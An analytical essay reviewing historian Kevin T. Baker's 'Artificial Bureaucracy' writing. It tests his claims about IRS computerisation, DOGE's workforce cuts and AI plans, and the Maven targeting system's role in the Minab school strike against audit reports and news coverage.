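# Kevin T. Baker's "Artificial Bureaucracy" essays on AI, DOGE and the federal government

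## Baker's starting point in 2023: AI as a form of bureaucracy

Kevin T. Baker, a historian of computing, writes Artificial Bureaucracy, a Substack newsletter that began in August 2023 as a history of computing in the US government from 1945 to 1995. In the first essay, Baker argued that artificial intelligence resembles a bureaucracy more than it resembles a person. The idea became topical in 2025 with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting and technology effort that President Trump created by executive order on 20 January and Elon Musk first led.

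Baker's personal home page lists a history PhD from Northwestern University, postdoctoral work in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and earlier jobs at the National Archives and in information technology. The dissertation, *World Processors*, is about 1970s computer models built to simulate the world's economy and environment together, including the one behind the 1972 report *Limits to Growth*. It argues that the modellers' technical methods were inseparable from their struggle for political legitimacy. Baker later wrote an essay on the politics of the game SimCity, which the history site Bunk dates to January 2019. Baker's readership has grown since then, and Longreads (2026) recommended the *Guardian* version of an essay on military targeting that first appeared in the newsletter.

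Two terms from the study of government matter to any argument about replacing officials with software. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, such as collecting taxes or paying benefits. Collecting a tax takes offices, records and trained people as well as a law. McBride (2025) complains in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* that discussions of AI rivalry between states often neglect state capacity. Discretion is the judgment an official uses to interpret a rule, notice an exception or see that a category does not fit. Baker holds in *Kill Chain* (2026), the targeting essay, that any organisation running on formal procedure needs somebody inside it to exercise discretion.

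### The IRS as the example

The launch essay opens in an Atlanta service centre of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Wires run all over a building that wasn't designed for them, and staff cross them on a raised metal gangway. The centre has carts of paper returns and terminals made by the computer firm Sperry. Roughly Daily reprinted the essay at length on 14 August 2023, in *Bureaucracy defends the status quo long past the time when the quo*.

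Roughly Daily introduces the scene as a visit in 1998, which looks like a mistake. Baker writes in the conditional ("the first thing you'd notice would be the wires"), as one would for an imagined walk through the building, and then compares the IRS of 2023 with that of the 1980s. The equipment also fits the 1980s. According to *Replacement of Service Center Computers Provides Lessons for the Future* (1987), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the IRS installed Sperry mainframes in its service centres between March 1982 and April 1983, and Sperry had become Unisys by September 1987.

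GAO's *Computer Technology At IRS* (1983) describes how a tax return moved through this system. Returns came by post to one of ten regional service centres. Clerks emptied the envelopes at "Tingle Tables", desks built for sorting, and passed each envelope over a light to check that it was empty. Tax examiners read the returns, moved misplaced figures to the right line and wrote codes on the paper that determined how the computer would treat each one. Data transcribers typed the figures in at terminals. A second transcriber retyped part of each return so that the computer could flag any mismatch. The centre's own mainframe checked the arithmetic. Returns that passed went onto a "good tape", and examiners worked through printed lists of the ones that failed.

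Every day, the good tapes were flown to Washington's two airports, where couriers collected them and drove them to the National Computer Center in Martinsburg, West Virginia. CBS News' *The IRS' monster computer, circa 1970* (1970) called the computer there the Martinsburg Monster. Once a week, the center's computers sorted the new transactions by Social Security number and ran them against the Individual Master File, the IRS's central system of taxpayer records. In July 1982, the file covered about 122 million taxpayers on 1,200 reels, and the average account took up less than a fifth of an inch of tape.

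Tapes also travelled back from Martinsburg, so trouble there affected Atlanta. The weekly run produced refund tapes, from which Treasury offices made out cheques, and notice tapes, from which the centres printed letters to taxpayers. It also produced lists of transactions the file had rejected, and fresh data for the terminals staff used to answer enquiries and pursue debts. The centres kept working copies of only about a tenth of their accounts. If Martinsburg stopped, they could go on opening envelopes and typing for a while, but most refunds, bills and corrections would stop at all ten centres at once. Baker writes that work across the country "could and frequently did shut down". The GAO's description supports the claim that this could happen, but the claim that it happened frequently is Baker's own.

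The Christian Science Monitor's *Taxpayers vs. computer* reported on a defective tape at the Philadelphia centre that listed payments from 26,000 businesses. The payments never reached the IRS's records, and the agency sent warning letters to firms that had paid. Workers in Philadelphia also contributed to the failure by ignoring repeated requests from the national computer centre.

Baker calls an agency like this a cyborg bureaucracy, meaning that its law, machines, software and clerical labour can no longer be separated. The artificial bureaucracy of the newsletter's title is the hardware and software through which an agency organises its work, makes decisions and understands itself. The service centres, for example, used more than 450 numeric codes to label kinds of work. Those codes routed batches of paper through the building, and managers also used them to plan staffing and appraise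 individual employees, so redesigning the codes would also have changed how supervisors measured clerks' work.

### Why the Individual Master File has lasted

According to History of Information's *The IRS Automates Income-Tax Processing*, the IRS won approval for a national data-processing system in 1959 and finished computerising income tax in 1966. Much of the Master File's code is in assembly language, in which a programmer spells out every processing step, usually for one brand of computer. Baker says the file has survived because Congress has severely underfunded the IRS and because the file has become embedded in the agency's job descriptions, work processes, union agreements and administrative law, so replacing it is more like surgery than a software upgrade.

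Congress did refuse to pay for the first attempt at replacement, but it did so out of fear of what the system might do, which is different from starving the IRS of money. In the 1970s the IRS spent six years planning a Tax Administration System at a cost of $649 million. Time's *An Overtaxed IRS* recounts that the plan reached Congress just after Watergate, when a president had used the IRS to harass his enemies. Members feared a more centralised, all-seeing tax agency and told the IRS simply to replace its worn-out machines.

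After that, shortage of money explains less, as the figures in Tax Notes' *The Modernization Program That Would Not Die* (2025) show. A redesign launched in 1982 had a budget of $83.6 million. From 1986 to 1995 the IRS spent $2.5 billion on modernisation, and by then the projected total was $8 billion. A new programme began in fiscal 1999, and Congress had appropriated $1.7 billion for it by February 2004, when the IRS commissioner admitted to missed deadlines and overruns. The agency had also signed a 15-year, $5 billion contract with Computer Sciences Corporation. In Route Fifty's *IRS foresees another decade of dependence on tape records* (1999), the IRS's technology chief, Paul Cosgrave, said that updating the Master File still took a week and that the agency would need at least ten years to stop using it entirely. In 2006 the IRS gave up on replacing its old systems outright and began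 to build on them. On the filing deadline in April 2018 the Master File system failed, and taxpayers could not pay or file electronically.

Unsteady funding is a more plausible problem for an $8 billion programme than too little funding, and Tax Notes records that Congress has pulled money from IRS projects. *A Historical Overview of the Computerization of the Internal Revenue Service* lists budget constraints among the obstacles, along with the politicisation of the agency, short leadership tenures, the risks of private contractors and concerns about taxpayers' privacy.

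The claim about entanglement has better support. By 1983 about 2,600 programs, with more than 3.6 million lines of code, supported the IRS's national applications. The GAO later found that the Master File's design constraints had kept the IRS from integrating the systems it built for particular functions, so employees saw account data that differed in format and content. The Sperry project shows how risky changes could be even when they left the Master File alone. It replaced only the computers in the service centres, for $102 million, while IRS staff rewrote about 1,500 programs for another $29 million. In 1985 refunds ran late, wrong notices went out and correspondence piled up.

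Yet the GAO's own explanation of what went wrong in 1985 was more ordinary. IRS staff had put rewritten programs into use before fully testing them, and nobody had adequate oversight of the project. Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In 1995 the GAO blamed weak management as well as technical shortcomings, and in 1997 a national commission blamed the lack of a consistent long-term vision. The National Academies, in an outside review of the redesign, concluded that the IRS's plans were not limited by technology and focused on how the agency would manage the transition.

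These findings fit Baker's view that the problem was never mainly technical, but they add poor management as a cause, which Baker leaves out. Entanglement made the Master File risky to change, and poor management explains much of why particular attempts failed. None of the official reviews that Tax Notes summarises lists union agreements or administrative law among the causes, though the auditors may not have been looking for them. For now, that part of the claim rests on Baker's reading of the agency. The file was still there when DOGE arrived in 2025.

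### From tax records to AI

Baker draws a general argument from this history, starting with the complaint that people who promote AI and people who dread it both talk as if the technology moved by itself, beyond anyone's control. Baker responds that governments have been handing work to computers for at least seventy years. The history may go back further. *A Big Brother's dream machine* (Times Higher Education, 2004), a review of Jon Agar's book *The Government Machine*, describes a British interest in making government routine and "mechanical" that began long before the electronic computer.

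Technology alone never determined how computerisation went. Negotiation, conflict, inertia and the choices of individual users shaped it too. When the IRS bought its Sperry computers, for example, it scored the bids out of 100, with up to 80 points for low cost and 20 for technical merit. A Hitachi system scored highest on technical merit but lost because Sperry was much cheaper. The Sperry machines then ran short of capacity. But hardware did set limits. If a file on tape took a week to update, everyone who used it had to work to a weekly schedule. McGee's *Mainframing America*, a dissertation on federal computing from 1940 to 1985, gives the machines more weight than Baker does, arguing that they fundamentally changed how officials collected and interpreted information.

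For the last step of the argument, Baker draws on Michael Mahoney, a historian of computing who argued that to study the history of software is to learn how groups of people put their worlds into a machine. The IRS's Master File, for example, could reject a transaction for any of 220 coded reasons. That list was in effect what tax officials had collectively learned about how a record can go wrong, and no single programmer knew all of it. Baker infers that the usual picture of machine intelligence, as something like one person's mind, has an "unwarranted individualistic bias". The essay compares it instead to the way an organisation knows things and acts on them, and concludes that "the story of AI is the story of bureaucracy."

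Mahoney's remark is about software that people wrote, and it is Baker who extends it to all machine intelligence. Others have made similar arguments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* builds on Herbert Simon, who worked on both AI and the theory of administration, and compares AI models to markets and bureaucracies as means of processing complex information. Mamo (2011), in *Post-Industrial Engineering*, links early computer science to the organisation of white-collar work. *What's old is new* (2024) goes further than Baker's launch essay by arguing that AI perfects bureaucracy.

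### Whether a model is a different kind of thing

The IRS computers stored records and applied fixed rules. When a transaction did not fit the Master File, an examiner at the service centre worked out why, sometimes by telephoning the taxpayer. A model that could read the return, the correspondence and the statute, and then settle the case, would be doing the examiner's job. The comparison with a records system would then be much weaker, because the model would take over the examiner's discretion as well as the clerical work around it.

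Engstrom's *The Automated State* separates worries about government AI that also applied to earlier technology from those more specific to AI. The first group includes error, bias, gaming, and weak oversight of what agencies buy. The second includes AI's power to draw inferences that violate privacy and its inability to give reasons in the way democratic government requires. Baker's history mainly concerns the first group. The IRS has been slow to adopt the kind of AI that raises the second. The Yale Journal on Regulation (2025) described the agency's automated tax guidance as a decision tree, a device that had existed on paper for over sixty years, although Gizmodo's *DOGE Laid Off the Humans. Now the IRS Is Deploying AI Agents* reports that the agency has begun using AI agents in several divisions.

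The 2023 argument can answer part of the objection. However capable a model became, it would still need legal authority to settle tax cases. It would still take its facts from the Master File and post its results there, somebody would still choose which cases it received, and a taxpayer who lost would still want somewhere to appeal. The comparison with bureaucracy can also apply to an intelligent model, since organisations reason too, often about things that no single member understands.

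Baker would probably reject the question as posed. *Context Widows*, another essay in the newsletter, treats the argument over what language models can "do" as a trap, because either answer makes the technology the protagonist. That is a fair warning to historians, but it is less useful to an agency deciding how many examiners to keep, because the model's competence is among the things it most needs to know. Competence would not settle the matter, though, because an examiner's judgment may do things for the IRS that no job description mentions. Baker later addressed this with the "bureaucratic double bind", in which an organisation needs discretion but cannot admit to it without weakening its claim to follow rules.

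## Baker on DOGE, 2024–2025: claims, precedents and predictions

A search found no essays by Baker on DOGE, so the comparison below between DOGE's record in 2025 and the 2023 launch essay is not Baker's. Two other essays in the newsletter, *Kill Chain* and *Context Widows*, do not mention DOGE.

The launch essay does imply a testable prediction, though a loose one with no date or number. In the passage that Roughly Daily reprinted, Baker wrote that updating the Individual Master File looks like a technical task but takes "considerable sociological, historical, legal, and political knowledge". If so, a team of engineers new to the IRS should have found its systems easy to criticise but hard to replace. A working replacement, built quickly by outsiders while the law and the union agreements stayed as they were, would be strong evidence against the prediction. Another missed deadline would be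 only weak evidence for it, because IRS projects have missed deadlines for more ordinary reasons, such as poor management.

### What DOGE did in 2025

The executive order of 20 January turned the US Digital Service, a federal unit that worked to improve government services, into the US DOGE Service. Moynihan (2026) explains in *DOGE vs. Civic Tech* that the order created two bodies, a permanent organisation with representatives in every agency and a temporary one due to end on 4 July 2026.

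Dismissals followed within weeks. Tavoulareas (2025), a founding member of the Digital Service, wrote in *DOGE Understands Something the US Policy Establishment Does Not* that many of its employees had already lost their jobs, including the official in charge of information security for the Veterans Affairs website. Most federal employees also received a "deferred resignation" offer, which would keep them on the payroll for some months if they agreed to leave. According to The American Prospect, the offer even went to federal judges, who have lifetime appointments, and a court temporarily paused it.

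Some of the cuts affected the government's own technologists. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) lists the closure of 18F, an in-house technology team at the General Services Administration (GSA); the halting of Direct File, the IRS's free online tax-filing service; and the departure of AI staff.

DOGE also gained access to agencies' systems quickly. The Conference Board's *DOGE Access to Federal Payment Systems* (2025) reported on 13 February that two staffers affiliated with DOGE had access to several Treasury payment systems. The Treasury bureau that runs those systems directs about $6 trillion a year in payments, including Social Security benefits and tax refunds. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *"DOGE" Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks* notes that senior civil servants had resisted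 the request for access and that press reports differed on what the staffers could do with it.

What DOGE did with agency data is less certain. Nover wrote in *Elon Musk's government takeover is powered by AI* that DOGE representatives at the Education Department had "reportedly" fed AI software sensitive data, including student loan records that identified individuals. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) relays a Washington Post account of agency data going through AI, and both articles may rest on the same reporting.

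The Treasury episode complicates the launch essay's lesson. Entanglement makes an old system hard to replace, but it does little to stop a new administration from taking control of it, and centralised software may even help. At the Treasury, two people with the right access could reach systems that pay tens of millions of people. The difficulty of modernising the Master File likewise did not protect the IRS from DOGE. Tavoulareas similarly concluded that the administration had understood technical infrastructure as "the infrastructure of everything". This fits Baker's idea of an artificial bureaucracy, in which the software is part of how an agency acts.

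### The AI that was supposed to do the work

Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who had become a senior official at the GSA, told its staff about an "A.I.-first strategy" that included a chatbot for the agency's contracts, according to a New Yorker article excerpted in beSpacific's *Elon Musk's AI Fuelled War on Human Agency*. Tech Policy Press' *DOGE Plan to Push AI Across the US Federal Government* reports that Shedd also claimed AI could replace many federal workers.

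*DOGE Expands AI-driven Automation of Government* (Kyrylenko, 2025) describes the February pilot of GSAi, the GSA's chatbot, which gave 150 people access but limited the data they could enter. A chatbot under such limits might help an official draft a letter, but to replace the official, it would need the official's files and probably some authority to act on them.

A much larger project, which aimed to replace 70,000 federal workers, was still recruiting in May. Shalev (2025), in *Musk's DOGE Planning to Replace 70,000 Federal Workers with AI*, reported that Anthony Jancso, a technology entrepreneur who had helped to staff DOGE, was hiring for it. The government had dismissed many workers months earlier, before it had software that could do their jobs.

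### The plan for the IRS

In March 2025, Sam Corcos, DOGE's temporary senior adviser on technology at the Treasury, argued on Fox News for modernising the IRS. Fox Business' *DOGE says IRS modernization program is $15B over budget* quotes Corcos describing old mainframes that ran assembly code and COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960. "Virtually every bank has already done this," Corcos said of moving to a modern system. He said the job typically took "a few years, maybe a few hundred million dollars" in industry, while the IRS was 35 years into its programme.

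That yardstick was the closest Corcos came to giving a timetable. The 35-year figure also combines several separate attempts. Tax Notes observed that none of its readers would be surprised by Corcos's first assessment, that the technology and the contracts badly needed an update.

The comparison with banks is a serious challenge to Baker, because banks also have old code, regulators and staff whose jobs depend on the software. If they could migrate, entanglement doesn't make migration impossible. But Corcos's point also supports Baker a little. If the IRS and the banks started with much the same machines, the reason the banks finished and the IRS didn't must be organisational. It could be the management failures that GAO found, or the law and labour agreements that Baker listed. A bank can drop an awkward product before it moves its accounts to a new system, but the IRS has to keep administering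 whatever tax law Congress has passed.

The IRS was preparing to lay off roughly 6,000 employees in the middle of tax season. On Baker's account, the effect on modernisation would depend on which employees left. Losing examiners who knew why the Master File rejected certain transactions would harm a migration out of proportion to their number, because somebody has to tell the programmers what the old system does and which of its oddities the law requires.

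DOGE also gained access to the Integrated Data Retrieval System, which IRS employees use to look up taxpayers' records. Notes on the Crises (2025) argues that access to this data, more than modernisation, was DOGE's immediate priority. If that is right, the plan is a poor test of Baker's argument, because reading records from an old system is far easier than replacing it.

The IRS case shows people attempting what Baker had called delicate surgery while the agency cut its staff. But neither Corcos's remarks nor the layoffs show that the obstacles Baker identified held up the work. That would require a specific example, such as a union agreement that delayed a new system or a tax rule that the new code got wrong.

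### The case for replacing officials

Supporters of DOGE had an argument for moving fast that doesn't depend on the GSA's chatbot. *DOGEmaxing* (2025), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, eight days after the executive order, presents DOGE as the fruition of an idea in a 2015 essay on how Uber and Estonia were "paving the way for software to eat the state". It starts from what political economists call the transition problem. "Our political theories tend to assume a more-or-less stable institutional regime," it says, and so they are much less help in explaining how one regime gives way to another, as when the Soviet system collapsed and Russia turned to capitalism.

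This answers the view that government can only change piece by piece, and Baker's own example gives the answer some support. If every careful reform of the Master File gets caught in the same rules and jobs, a shock may look like the only option left. In reply, the launch essay suggests that software began taking over work at the IRS in the 1960s and the bureaucracy survived by growing around it. A shock can remove the people from that arrangement in a few weeks, but the rules they applied stay in force and taxpayers still expect their refunds.

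The same think tank offered a historical precedent in *The DOGE of the 1880s* (2025). In 1887 an angry Congress confronted a bureaucracy that used archaic technology, was badly behind on its work and had many employees who didn't turn up. The essay urges lawmakers who support DOGE to learn from the congressional investigations that helped drive reform that decade. Those investigations are a better precedent for an inquiry by Congress than for the events of early 2025, when the firings began within a month.

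Tech Policy Press describes an experiment in which researchers asked computer scientists to turn bankruptcy law into software. The participants finished quickly, and one remarked that the task seemed very simple, but the researchers found errors and legal misconceptions throughout the results. Even so, 79% of the participants said they would be comfortable with their tool replacing bankruptcy judges. The experiment tested people writing legal rules into code, so it provides little evidence about how well a language model would read the same statute. But it supports Baker's narrower point that a programmer can misjudge how much legal knowledge a seemingly technical job requires.

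## Baker's later argument about automation and judgment, 2025–2026

The launch essay left open what an agency loses when software takes over an official's judgment. Baker took up the question in *Kill Chain*, his March 2026 essay on military targeting. "Kill chain" is a military term for the steps between detecting a target and destroying it. Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* summarises what appears to be the *Guardian* version of the essay. *Kill Chain* does not discuss DOGE or domestic work such as tax and benefits, so readers can draw lessons for them only by analogy.

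### How an organisation loses its judgment

Baker begins his argument with the bureaucratic double bind, in which an organisation needs its staff to use discretion but can't admit it. A procedure looks more like a suggestion if its results depend on who is on duty, so staff use their judgment and say they are following the procedure.

Hidden judgment is easy to cut because a reformer who times the process sees a meeting, or a second look at a file, only as delay. The reformer then has software carry out the written steps and keeps fewer staff. Baker calls the result encoded bureaucracy and writes that it "does not bend. It shatters." The old rules all still apply, but nobody is in a position to notice when a case doesn't fit them.

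Much of Baker's argument comes from older books. Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that organisations adopt numerical rules because numbers are easier to defend than judgment, whether or not they are more accurate. An official who can cite a score is harder to accuse of favouritism than one who has to explain a hunch. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that managers gain control of work by separating conception (deciding what to do) from execution. Baker applies this to Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, who admires how bees pass on information without weekly reports or meetings. Baker sees such meetings as the place where people could object.

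Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) is about how formal plans obscure the work that produces results. Baker adds that a plan always looks complete afterwards, because it leaves out whatever didn't fit its categories. A file that wrongly describes a school as a military building looks as complete as a correct one.

The weakest step in Baker's argument is the claim that organisations can't admit they need judgment. He quotes a 1998 US Air Force targeting guide that did admit it, describing the best analysis as "reasoned thought with facts and conclusions, not a checklist." But according to Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer whose research Baker relies on, once a target was on a PowerPoint slide, staff in practice had many ways to add to its file and few ways to question it. An organisation can therefore lose judgment even while its manuals praise it, and momentum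 may matter as much as the need to look rule-bound.

### Maven and the arithmetic of speed

Baker's main example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software for the US military. Operators used to move data by hand between eight or nine separate systems, which Maven brought together in one interface. An operator can now turn a point on a map into a formal detection with three clicks. The target then moves through columns, as on a project-management board, and the software ranks the available weapons for an officer to choose from.

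There is a good case for some of this automation. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Without software to make a first pass, nobody would look at most of the pictures. The Pentagon originally hoped that machines would review the imagery and leave analysts more time to think. Baker complains that the military used the time saved to go faster with fewer people. About 2,000 people worked on targeting in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while twenty soldiers handled the same volume in Army exercises with Maven.

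By 2024 the stated goal was a thousand targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Twenty operators sharing the work would have 72 seconds for each decision, while 2,000 people would have two hours.

These figures were a goal, and the actual pace of the war was slower. According to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*, Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day of the US war with Iran. That is one every 86 seconds over 24 hours, and twenty operators would have had nearly half an hour for each. Baker's count of 6,000 targets struck in three weeks works out to one every five minutes.

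The saving in staff is also uncertain. Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which relays an investigation by *The Economist*, quotes the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the Army corps that tested it. He said it could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower. Baker's figures imply a hundredth, though the two estimates may cover different work. With 200 people instead of 20, even a thousand decisions an hour would leave twelve minutes of staff time for each.

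However, some reviews can be very short even when the average is longer. *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war*, a newsletter essay from the same period, cites a +972 Magazine report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as targets. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male. An army can rush such decisions even at a rate far below Baker's thousand an hour.

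### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Baker writes that the strike killed between 175 and 180 people. Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead in its October update, most of them children, and identified victims by name where it could.

Baker blames an outdated record and a hurried process. A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the school building as military years after a wall had separated it from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, and Maven processed that list. The school was on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings, but "nobody searched," Baker writes, and nobody was going to when making a thousand decisions an hour.

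Baker rejects the idea that Anthropic's language model Claude chose the school, though much of the public argument was about whether it had. Drawing on public material, he writes that the parts of Maven that find targets use computer vision and combine data from different sensors. Palantir added language models only in late 2024, to summarise documents and answer queries.

There is strong evidence that the record was outdated. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that, according to a preliminary military investigation, officers at US Central Command had created the strike coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error.

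Claude's part is less clear than Baker suggests. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times described a smaller role, in which Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Amnesty International USA noted that Anthropic's chief executive had admitted not knowing whether or how the military used the company's software to select targets. Even if Claude helped sort the list, the false label was years older than the model. Baker is probably right about where the error came from, but too confident about what Claude did that day.

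Reports in July complicated the rest of Baker's account. According to Reed's *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officers had received warnings that the target intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of them said commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Yuan (2026), summarising the CNN report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly. Analysts therefore updated records of mobile threats, such as missile launchers and aircraft, first, and many lower-priority sites had to wait.

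This fits poorly with the idea of encoded bureaucracy. The databases had a rule that somebody must update old entries before use, but people overrode it. Software that applied the rule as written, with no way to bypass it, would have blocked use of the school's entry until an analyst had checked it. The commanders used their discretion to skip the check. The reports support a different part of Baker's argument, that people under pressure treat checking as delay. They also fit Baker's complaint that calling the strike an "AI problem" lets the people responsible avoid blame.

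The claim that "nobody searched" also needs correcting. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, using a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Seven years before the strike, the analyst had exercised the judgment Baker values, but the finding never reached the target list.

The official explanation may still change parts of this account. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but in mid-July the Pentagon still called the inquiry ongoing. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That suggests poorly maintained records long before the war, as well as haste at the end.

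### Whether slower review prevents mistakes

Baker's best evidence that deliberation can prevent mistakes comes from the air operations centre for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where British and American officers led different shifts. A study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe found that the British reconsidered risks more methodically before approving a strike and often kept the operation from moving too fast. British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage.

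The comparison is flawed because the British also worked under stricter rules of engagement. Those rules, rather than better use of discretion, may explain some of the difference, and software can enforce a strict rule. Some of the targeting in 2003 also went badly, even with 2,000 people working on it. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target. Baker blames the speed of the process, but bad intelligence could have produced the same result in a slower one.

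The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is harder for Baker to explain. During NATO's air war over Kosovo, the CIA proposed a strike on a Yugoslav supply directorate. The agency's analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they worked out a location from three outdated maps. They settled on a building 440 metres from the directorate, which was the Chinese embassy's new site. The State Department knew the embassy had recently moved, but the military's database did not include the move.

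The target then passed several human reviews, each relying on the one before, so a single mistake looked like repeated confirmation. On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts but could not articulate a concern when asked specifically about collateral damage. The strike went ahead and killed three Chinese journalists.

Maven was nearly two decades away, and plenty of people were available to exercise judgment. The reviewers lacked an independent source of information, such as a call to the State Department. The analyst had doubts, but headquarters asked about only one kind of problem, much as one would expect from Suchman's work. Keeping more people in the process would help only if some of them could check the facts for themselves and had the authority to stop a strike.

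### Language models and the goals of science

Finding targets can also become a goal in itself. In the Kosovo war the NATO commander, Wesley Clark, demanded two thousand targets, which made it easy to justify one by almost any link to the Yugoslav government. Baker discusses this kind of problem in *Context Widows*, an essay on language models in science. The title puns on "context window", the amount of text a model can take in at once, and "widow", a printer's word for a line stranded at the top of a page. The essay is undated, but it cites research from 2025, and *Science, large language models and goal displacement*, a thread on the forum Tildes, quoted it by early February 2026.

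Baker's main example is the citation count. In the 1960s Eugene Garfield's Institute for Scientific Information built tools to help researchers find the important papers when there were too many to read. Universities later used the counts to decide whom to hire and promote, and researchers adapted. People usually respond by invoking Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Baker finds this unhelpful because it leads reformers to look for a better measure.

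Baker prefers "goal displacement", a term from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1940 that organisations come to treat a means as an end. On this view, the problem is an institution that can't function without metrics, and a better index would only give people a new target. Merton warned Garfield about this danger in 1974 while serving on the institute's board of advisers. Baker argues that language models sped up a system that already rewarded volume.

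Baker has better evidence for the old problem than for the claim that AI is accelerating it. The publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023 over compromised peer review and paper mills, which sell fake research. Baker says this is not mainly a story about AI. The essay's clearest AI case is a single paper with an absurd generated picture of a rat, and the journal retracted that paper within 72 hours. Goodhart's law and goal displacement are compatible, since Goodhart's law describes what happens to the number and goal displacement describes what happens to the organisation. Baker's preference between them would matter most in choosing a remedy, but the essay offers no programme of reform.

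Goal displacement explains some of the military cases better than a lack of discretion does. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. The CIA found that the claims for one year exceeded the number of trucks believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. People still exercised judgment throughout that campaign, but they used it to raise the count.

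### Tax, benefits and licences

*Our Spreadsheet Overlords*, by another writer in The Ideas Letter, treats DOGE itself as a form of digital bureaucracy. Baker's argument about targeting can also apply to civilian agencies, though some steps carry over better than others. IRS examiners who sort out rejected returns do the interpreting that Baker describes, but a manager who times their work sees only slow cases. A benefits office could overlook its staff's interpretive work in the same way.

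The double bind is less severe in these agencies because the law often grants discretion openly. A tax statute can let officials waive a penalty for reasonable cause, and a licensing board may have written authority to make exceptions. Rights of appeal also exist because the first decision may be wrong.

Administrative mistakes are also easier to undo than targeting mistakes. If a tax agency wrongly withholds a refund, the taxpayer will probably complain, and the agency can pay it later with interest. The people in a building misidentified as a target get no chance to complain. An agency could therefore reasonably accept an error rate in automated first decisions that would be indefensible in choosing targets.

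Some of the harm is still permanent. A family that loses its benefits may fall behind on the rent before anyone hears the appeal, and back payment won't reverse an eviction. A software error also repeats in every case it applies to, while a careless examiner's mistakes affect only the cases they handle. And some people never appeal, because they don't understand the decision or assume the computer is right.

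Appeals need officials with discretion to hear them. Baker's argument applies almost in full to an agency that automates its first decisions and also cuts its appeals staff. The argument is much weaker if the agency keeps that staff, because officials still exercise judgment at a later stage. Waiting times and the share of appeals that succeed would help distinguish these cases, but a fall in the number of appeals could mean either better decisions or more people giving up.

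## The federal government after DOGE: results and competing explanations

DOGE's temporary organisation ended on 4 July 2026, the date set in the executive order. By then the government had far fewer employees than before but was spending more. The IRS still processed most tax returns on time, and AI had spread through the agencies, mostly as an aid to the remaining staff.

### Staff and savings

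The Office of Personnel Management's running count, *Workforce Changes*, shows a net loss of 258,108 federal employees between 20 January 2025 and September 2026, though some Pentagon figures are incomplete. Nearly all of that loss seems to have come in the first year. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports nearly 378,000 departures and about 127,000 hires at 22 major agencies during 2025, which left them more than 11% smaller.

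The cuts ranged from about 1% at the Department of Homeland Security to over 45% at the Department of Education. The administration's political priorities explain that range better than differences in what software could do. Both departments handle huge numbers of forms and case files, so software is unlikely to explain the gap.

The clearest link to DOGE's early months is the deferred resignation offer, which 141,084 people accepted. Neither OPM nor GAO separates DOGE's share of the losses from the effects of the president's hiring freeze and other orders. Fox Business' *Numbers show how much Trump has slashed government workforce* cites a Reuters finding that most of those who left did so voluntarily, though many had to decide while agencies were carrying out layoffs.

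The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* calls the drop in the federal workforce the largest in a single year since the 1990s, when President Clinton put Vice President Al Gore in charge of "reinventing" government. In *The DOGE Time Bombs*, Kamarck (2026) writes that Clinton and Gore used a scalpel, sparing important functions, while Musk used a chainsaw.

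The savings are much harder to establish. On its website, the "Wall of Receipts", DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, of which $110 billion came from ending contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) audited that $110 billion, though DOGE did not answer the auditors' questions. The audit found that DOGE had not used its own published method for most of the contract savings. For 96% of the grant savings, DOGE had given too little information for anyone to check the method. One entry listed $1.7 billion in savings from a military health contract that nobody had ended or reduced. The site's total for leases, $113 million, was more than twice the sum of its own entries, and 108 of the 264 leases were already on their way to termination before DOGE existed.

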